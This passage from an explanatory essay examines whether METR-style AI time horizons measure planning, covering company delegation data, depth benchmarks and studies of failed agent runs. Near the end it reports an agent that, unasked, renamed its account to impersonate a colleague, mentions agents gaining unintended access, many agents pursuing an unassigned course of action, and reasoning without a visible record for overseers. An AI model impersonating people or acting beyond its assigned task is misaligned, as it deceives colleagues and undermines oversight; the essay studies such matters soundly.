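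If the estimates describe researchers who know the code, a 16-minute task would take a newcomer between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. The top of that range exceeds the 4 hours measured for Mythos Preview, so knowledge of the code could explain the whole gap between OpenAI's record and that measurement, but not the 33-fold gap to the inferred estimate. Google's nine minutes would become 45 minutes to 2.7 hours, which would explain only part of its gap to either figure.

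Naam notes that the *AI 2027* team had warned of such a gap. He objects that the actual gaps are several times larger than the tenfold gap METR expected. But the factor of 18 in METR's own data is larger than ten, and an error of that size in the companies' estimates of human time would undermine much of his first claim.

This explanation affects the level of the horizon much more than its growth, since a constant factor leaves the doubling time unchanged.

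### Impossible requests and broken tools

Some requests fail whatever the agent does. A researcher may ask for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver or describe the wrong file, or the cluster may go down halfway through. METR removes such tasks from its suite when it finds them. Records of real work still include them, which limits the success rate an agent can reach.

If 10% or 20% of the requests at OpenAI were impossible at every task length in both months, repeating the two-point calculation for the remaining requests would give quite different 80% horizons.

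| Share of requests that no agent could complete | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

A fixed share of impossible requests shortens the 80% horizon and makes its growth look slower. As agents improve, these requests account for a larger share of their failures. The 50% horizon is affected less because 50% is further below the highest success rate agents can reach.

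Naam's 16-minute figure includes such an allowance, and he reports that adjusting it changes his overall conclusions little. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share. The effect is too small to close the gap by itself, since 44 minutes is still only a twelfth of his benchmark-based estimate of 8.8 hours.

When a request is vague rather than impossible, a good colleague would work out what the researcher probably meant, or ask. If an agent instead carries out a careful plan for the wrong job, that mistake counts against its usefulness, and arguably against its planning too, since it misjudged what its actions were supposed to achieve.

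### Which tasks people hand over

According to Infobae and the Russian report, OpenAI warned that some of the rise in success may come from changes in what researchers delegate. This is plausible because the September report found that use of agents grew notably between January and August for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates in November.

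A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. In March a team gives its agents 20 monitoring tasks and 80 tasks writing code to run finished models. In October it gives them 60 and 40. If the success rates stay at 79% and 25% throughout, the overall rate rises from 36% to 57%, although the agents haven't improved at either kind of task.

The mix could also have shifted the other way, toward harder tasks. OpenAI found that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, and a researcher who trusts an agent more will probably also give it harder tasks of the same length. The measured rise would then be too small. Researchers also have less reason to avoid tasks that an agent is likely to fail, because by mid-October more than two thirds of them were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak.

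Delegation may also explain part of the flat October curve. People often do a simple five-minute job themselves, since writing the request takes a minute or two and checking the result takes longer. The short jobs left for the agent would then be unusually awkward. With long jobs, people have more reason to choose ones they expect an agent to manage. Both habits would bring the success rates of short and long tasks closer together and shorten the 80% horizon. METR avoids this problem by giving every agent the same tasks.

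### Records that only the companies can check

OpenAI and Google hold the data, and no outside group has published a check of these success rates. OpenAI also uses an AI system to classify which of its tasks succeeded. TechRadar reports that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. If the system counted such work as successful, OpenAI's rates would be too high.

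Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could make the published success rates too high or too low. Suppose OpenAI could not establish what happened in 30 of every 100 tasks, and agents succeeded in 46% of the rest. The true rate could then be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Tasks that a researcher quietly abandoned seem more likely to be failures than successes, which suggests the published rates are a little high.

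The companies' incentives are mixed. OpenAI has announced a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and benefits from signs of progress. A company may also prefer not to find that its models have crossed a threshold that calls for new safeguards. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing rates this low two months after announcing its research intern, and Naam praises it for setting the standard on transparency. He criticises Anthropic for not releasing comparable data. His essay therefore has no figures for work at Anthropic, whose model had the longest measured 80% horizon on his chart.

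### Faster research despite short horizons

The best evidence against reading Naam to mean that agents matter little is METR's investigation inside Anthropic, which found that progress there had nearly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi gives METR's interval for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, compared with March 2024 to October 2025, and reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. Zvi was not responding to Naam, whose essay appeared later.

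Anthropic had METR redact some of the findings that supported these conclusions, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Naam and Zvi, who are on opposite sides of the argument, both object to the redactions. Zvi also notes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, and that the public models alone fit a single jump with Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace.

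A short 80% horizon is compatible with a rapid gain in research speed, because researchers run several agents at once, check the results and correct them, rather than leaving agents alone with a day's work. TechRadar reports that testing an experimental tool now takes one day instead of several. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with OpenAI's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

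Naam's figures are therefore evidence against forecasts that agents will soon carry out month-long projects by themselves. They are much weaker evidence that AI is not speeding up research, because the speed of research depends on what people and agents do together.

The interventions are the most informative part of these records for the planning condition, but OpenAI has published only how often they happen. A researcher who gives a stuck agent a database password leaves the planning to the agent, while one who explains that the whole approach is wrong takes over the planning, at least for a while. Each action counts as one intervention in a successful task of four to eight hours.

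## Separating planning from the other reasons a task takes long

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, which includes time spent on things other than planning. A task may take long because it involves a lot of work, because the person has to learn something first, because there are many pages to read, or because a program is slow to run. It may also take long because each decision depends on the result of the last one, and this is the only one of these reasons that calls for planning.

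### What a person's time contains

The bookkeeper who needs two hours to combine a shop's sales records might spend 20 minutes reading files, 25 learning the shop's accounting program, 15 waiting for it to export data and 40 copying figures between layouts. She then spends the last 20 minutes finding out why the total disagrees with the bank statement, and each thing she finds determines where she looks next. An agent that completes this work gets credit for a two-hour task, although only 20 minutes of the bookkeeper's time involved a chain of decisions.

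Much of a task's length can come from things other than planning. In one issue from METR's own code, a plotting step crashed because it tried to save its output in a folder that did not exist. Kwa and colleagues report that a maintainer fixed this in 5 minutes and an outside contractor in 81, and that both fixes were good enough to merge. The contractor presumably spent nearly all of the extra 76 minutes learning the code and its tools. OpenAI's o1, which then had a time horizon of 39 minutes, averaged 0.875 out of 1 on the same issue.

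This task took contractors 81 minutes, but o1's score on it is better evidence of what the model already knew than of an ability to plan for 81 minutes. The contractors asked questions such as what DVC (a tool for tracking data files) was, while the models consistently knew the tools.

### METR's case for length

METR uses task length because it seemed to capture what agents lacked. In early 2025 the best models beat experts on most exam-style problems but could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant, which METR attributed to trouble stringing steps together. Its results fit this explanation. Models of the time passed almost all tasks that took people less than four minutes and fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours.

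METR also tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they contain many separate parts, such as a thousand one-hour maths problems. It defines a task as a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces.

The falling success rates don't by themselves establish METR's explanation, because success would also fall with task length if agents made mistakes at a constant rate, as in Ord's half-life model. Models can also fail short tasks because they lack a particular skill. According to Second Thoughts, models in 2025 could solve almost none of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, though people often solve one in a few minutes.

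### Two eight-hour tasks

Suppose a company gives an agent two jobs that would each take an employee about eight hours. One is to correct 100 supplier records, at just under five minutes each. The other is to move the company's order system to a new database in four two-hour stages, each building on the result of the one before.

If an agent corrects each supplier record with 99% accuracy, it has a 37% chance of getting all 100 right. If it passes each of the four stages of a database move 78% of the time, it also has a 37% chance of finishing. The two jobs look the same on METR's chart, but the agent fails at them for different reasons. It could raise its chance on the records to 90% without planning any better, by becoming careful enough to reach 99.9% accuracy per record. To improve on the database move, it might have to foresee in the first stage what the third will need.

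METR's rule would exclude the supplier records, since 100 people could each correct one. The rule works less well for the many jobs that combine planning with repetitive work, such as a database move that also involves correcting a few hundred entries. An agent may also write a short program that corrects every record, completing eight hours of human work with a few minutes' thought.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, draw a similar contrast in software between 100 independent renames and a change that has to pass from a database to the programs that use it. They want benchmarks to report how many separately checkable stages each task has and how many of those stages lie on the longest chain of dependent stages. Both numbers depend on how the tester divides up the task.

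### Measuring how deep a task is

The number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of how many a task needs. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) points out that an agent may take 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part, which does not make the task long. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) therefore defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions the task itself requires. It separates this from how much text a model can take in at once and from whether a system remembers anything between sessions.

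Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, turned this idea into a measurement for command-line tasks. They distinguish a task's work from its depth. Work is the number of operations needed by someone who already knows everything about the system. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read the output of one turn before it can choose the commands for the next.

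They estimate work by counting the lines in a reference solution. To estimate depth, they tell an agent how many turns it may take and stop it at that limit. The limits run from 1 to 80 turns, and the depth is the smallest limit at which either of two models passes the task.

The researchers applied this to 734 tasks from six datasets, four of them generated automatically. Of the generated tasks that a model could solve, 94% needed no more than three turns. In many of them, the agent wrote every command in its first turn and never read any output. Tasks with more depth were harder for models even after allowing for the amount of work, but the number of turns a model took did not predict difficulty after the same adjustment.

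Huang and colleagues then built 105 deeper tasks. In each segment, the usual method goes wrong, and the agent can discover this only by trying it. None of six current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed as many as half of these tasks.

These results support METR's idea that dependent steps are hard for agents, but depth is not quite the same as planning. An agent that foresees three possible outcomes can write one script that handles them all, finishing in one turn what takes an agent with less foresight four turns. Depth mostly measures how often the environment surprises the agent, so it comes closest to measuring the ability to revise. It also includes turns spent reading long output or waiting for slow commands.

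The audit did not cover METR's suite. METR's prototypical long task, repairing a system where each fix exposes new faults, would be deep by this measure. But an agent could do much of an eight-hour programming task in one long reply if it already knew what to write.

### Supplying the plan

If planning were the main obstacle on long tasks, agents should do much better when they are given the plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total.

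For example, if the dictionary assigns −40 to "river", 12 to "apple" and 7 to "stone", the correct running totals after each word are −40, −28 and −21. The list of words is the plan and the dictionary contains all the necessary knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in this part of the experiment, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models completed more turns before making an error than smaller ones did, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

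Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability p and one error ruins the task, the number of steps at which it has a 50% chance of success is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, a model with 90% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy the length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish. Sinha and colleagues note that METR's horizons can therefore grow exponentially even while gains in single-step accuracy shrink.

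Suppose each of METR's tasks consisted of steps that take a person ten seconds. The first GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes would be 21 steps, and completing them all half the time would require 96.8% accuracy per step. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours would be 5,760 steps and require 99.988%. A steady fall in careless errors could then account for all the growth between the two models, without any improvement in planning. This is only a possibility, because the calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant and that agents never recover from mistakes, and agents' failures in METR's data don't follow so simple a rule.

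In the experiment, accuracy fell as the task went on. To test whether the growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it caused the drop, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, and this was true even of very large models. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100.

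Prompting ordinary models to write out their working before each answer did not remove the effect of earlier wrong answers on accuracy. The reasoning versions of Qwen3, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. One possible reason is that they did not refer back to their earlier answers. Ignoring them helps when they are unreliable, but in a real project an agent often needs to know what it did earlier.

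Reasoning made an even larger difference when models had to add many numbers in a single turn. Without reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. Models that used reasoning could add far more with a success rate of at least 80%: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, xAI's Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. The plan was the same for all of them, so the differences must come from execution.

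This is good evidence that length alone can make a model fail even when it has nothing to plan. It is weaker evidence about METR's tasks, because METR's agents can run Python, and a one-line program can add 2,000 numbers without error. Real tasks also include steps that no program can do, such as judging whether an error message matters. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that progress on their task is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long real-world tasks.

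### Answering without written reasoning

Another way to separate the factors is to stop the model from writing anything before it answers, including its working, or chain of thought (CoT). ryan_greenblatt (2025) did this with maths problems in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* and estimated time horizons from the results.

The human times are Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long the median participant in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, would need for each problem. In an earlier experiment, repeating the problem in the prompt substantially improved the results, so performance under this restriction depends partly on how much text the model processes before it has to answer.

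A model in this test takes no actions, receives no feedback and has no chance to revise. It gives a single answer to a problem that a person might solve in five minutes through a series of written steps. The length of a maths problem in human minutes is therefore weak evidence of how many separate decisions a model makes.

The measure also matters for risk, because a model that can work out more without writing can plan more without leaving a record for people to read.

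### Predicting a long task from its parts

Peng and colleagues propose measuring how much difficulty length adds by comparing an agent's results on a whole task with its results on the parts. A tester runs the agent on each stage separately, with the earlier stages already completed correctly, then multiplies the success rates to predict the rate for the whole task. An agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something about the whole task adds difficulty beyond that of its stages.

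The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the predicted result to the actual one. Here it is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4. A residual of zero means that ordinary slips explain the decline, and a negative one means that the agent does better on the whole task than its performance on the parts predicts. The cause of a positive residual could be a cluttered history, damage from earlier steps, or a forgotten goal, and the residual alone can't be used to tell which.

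The available results are mixed. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of requests to online services, in which later requests depend on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 passed single steps 94.9% of the time. At that rate, it would pass every step of a 20-step chain about 35% of the time, but it completed 72.7% of these chains. Some of the difference arises because a chain is marked only on its final step and on the earlier results that later steps need, so harmless errors don't count. The rest may come from skill at recovering from errors.

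In software, agents do much worse when they have to build on their own work. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark of 100 chains of related bug reports. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. In the baseline setting, where agents inherited their changes, almost half of the later failures (318 of 663) were on bugs the same systems fixed when starting from correct code.

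SWE-Milestone, which tests agents on larger steps in a project's development, shows an even larger gap. Scores were around 80% or higher when agents attempted each step from a clean starting point, but the best score was 38% when they did the steps continuously. One agent fell from 93.2% to 21.1% on the scikit-learn project.

ChainSWE comes close to isolating dependence, because the bugs are the same in both conditions and only the code around them differs. But a person who inherited the flawed code would also need longer to fix the next bug, so human time also differs between the conditions. The drop could also come from poor foresight or plain mistakes in the first fix.

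None of these experiments holds human time fixed while varying how much the steps depend on one another. A tester could do this with pairs of four-hour tasks, one made up of separate repairs and the other a chain in which each repair reveals the next one needed. The same engineers would attempt both to confirm that they take equally long. If agents passed both equally often, dependence between decisions would not explain why they find long tasks hard. If they passed the separate repairs far more often, two suites with identical human times could give very different horizons, and a testing organisation could lengthen a model's measured horizon by choosing tasks whose steps depend less on one another.

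### Where failed runs go wrong

Records of failed runs offer more direct evidence of planning, but the results depend on what counts as a planning failure. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause and attributed only 4 of GPT-4's 31 and 6 of o1's 32 to "poor planning or tool choice". They used this category only for plans that looked unworkable from the start and for tools that could not have done the job.

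The definition of planning is narrow because it excludes repeating a failed action, which is a failure to revise, and giving up early, which is a failure to keep to an objective. If those count too, planning accounts for 24 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 24 of o1's 32. Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning accounts for 6 and 7 respectively, and these failures are the most like those in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. On the broader definition, most failures on METR's tasks involved planning, although the samples are small and the models are old.

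*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,794 runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The failures mostly came from mistaken beliefs about facts, typically began within the first few steps, and often went unnoticed until it was too late to recover. This suggests that long tasks are hard partly because an early false belief has more time to do damage.

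Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced each of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents back to the earliest error that led to the failure. The median error came 18% of the way through the run. Wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information accounted for 42% of these errors, and invented facts or results accounted for another 26%.

The agents were very poor at revising:

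- In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only 7 of them.
- In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on.
- Agents or their tools noticed that something was wrong in 29 runs, but no response fully corrected the mistaken belief. A typical new plan changed the next action and kept the belief that had caused the trouble.

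Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude, to annotate the runs and did not check how far human annotators would agree. They did compare Claude's annotations with existing human labels, which gives some reassurance. Claude placed the crucial error within one step of the human label in 59% of cases, and where they differed, Claude's was usually earlier. Claude annotated only failed runs, so the results don't show how often agents make an early error, notice it and go on to succeed. Still, if horizons track planning, agents with longer horizons should have fewer failures of the sort found in these runs.

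A pass rate would count some failures against agents that did not cause them. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and in 25 of those runs the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

### Results for each planning ability

The table relates these experiments to the four abilities that a planning test could measure. The last column shows what an evaluator can infer when an agent passes a long, automatically scored task.

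| Ability | Most direct evidence | What a pass on a long task shows |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing steps that depend on earlier ones | No model passed half of Huang and colleagues' deep tasks | Some ability, if the task is deep and not just bulky |
| Revising after a failure | Agents in Wang and colleagues' failed runs rarely used evidence against their beliefs | Strong evidence if the agent's first approach failed, and little if it met no setback |
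| Keeping to an objective | Half of o1's failures in Kwa and colleagues' sample were early abandonment | That the agent kept going until it met a goal stated at the start |
| Acting where other people respond | None of the experiments above tests it | Almost nothing |

An evaluator has to read the runs to apply the last column, because a pass rate counts an agent that recovered from three setbacks the same as one that wrote the right program immediately. METR's reviewers already read runs they suspect of cheating. They could also record how often successful agents changed their approach, which would show whether agents with longer time horizons are also better at revising their approach.

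### What an assigned task leaves out

In nearly every test of task length, the tester decides what the agent should achieve and how to tell whether it has. Instructions for HCAST tasks usually run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. The agent still has to choose sub-goals along the way, such as writing a test before changing a program. Carlsmith's argument depends on a different kind, such as gaining access or resources that nobody intended the agent to have.

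Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository. Without being told to, it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An automatic test would record only that the agent never copied the repository. The test would record the same pass for an agent that got the address by a similar trick as for one that asked Turner for it.

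METR's method doesn't count sub-goals like these, however harmful or clever they are, unless a reviewer decides that the agent cheated. In July 2026, many AI agents worked together on a long course of action that nobody had assigned to them, and no time horizon describes what they did.

Opponents are also nearly absent from Kwa and colleagues' suite. In five tasks the agent must write code that withstands an adversary, and newer models did much better than older ones at defeating an opposing strategy. But it is easier to defend against a known kind of attack than against someone who watches the defence and changes the attack. A person facing such an opponent has to predict what the opponent believes and will do next, and the time this takes depends on how good the opponent is. Eight hours against a beginner would count as the same task length as eight hours against an expert.

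Irreversible mistakes, which most clearly call for planning, are also rare in the suite. Kwa and colleagues rated each task on whether a fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the score through a mistake in the first half of the work. The main irreversible mistake an agent could make was submitting an answer too early.

Outside a test, an agent cannot always start again. Wang and colleagues note that when current software restores an agent to an earlier state, the agent can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments. In 92 of the runs they sampled, agents touched no shared or outside system, so even their study of failures offers little evidence about how agents handle mistakes they can't undo.
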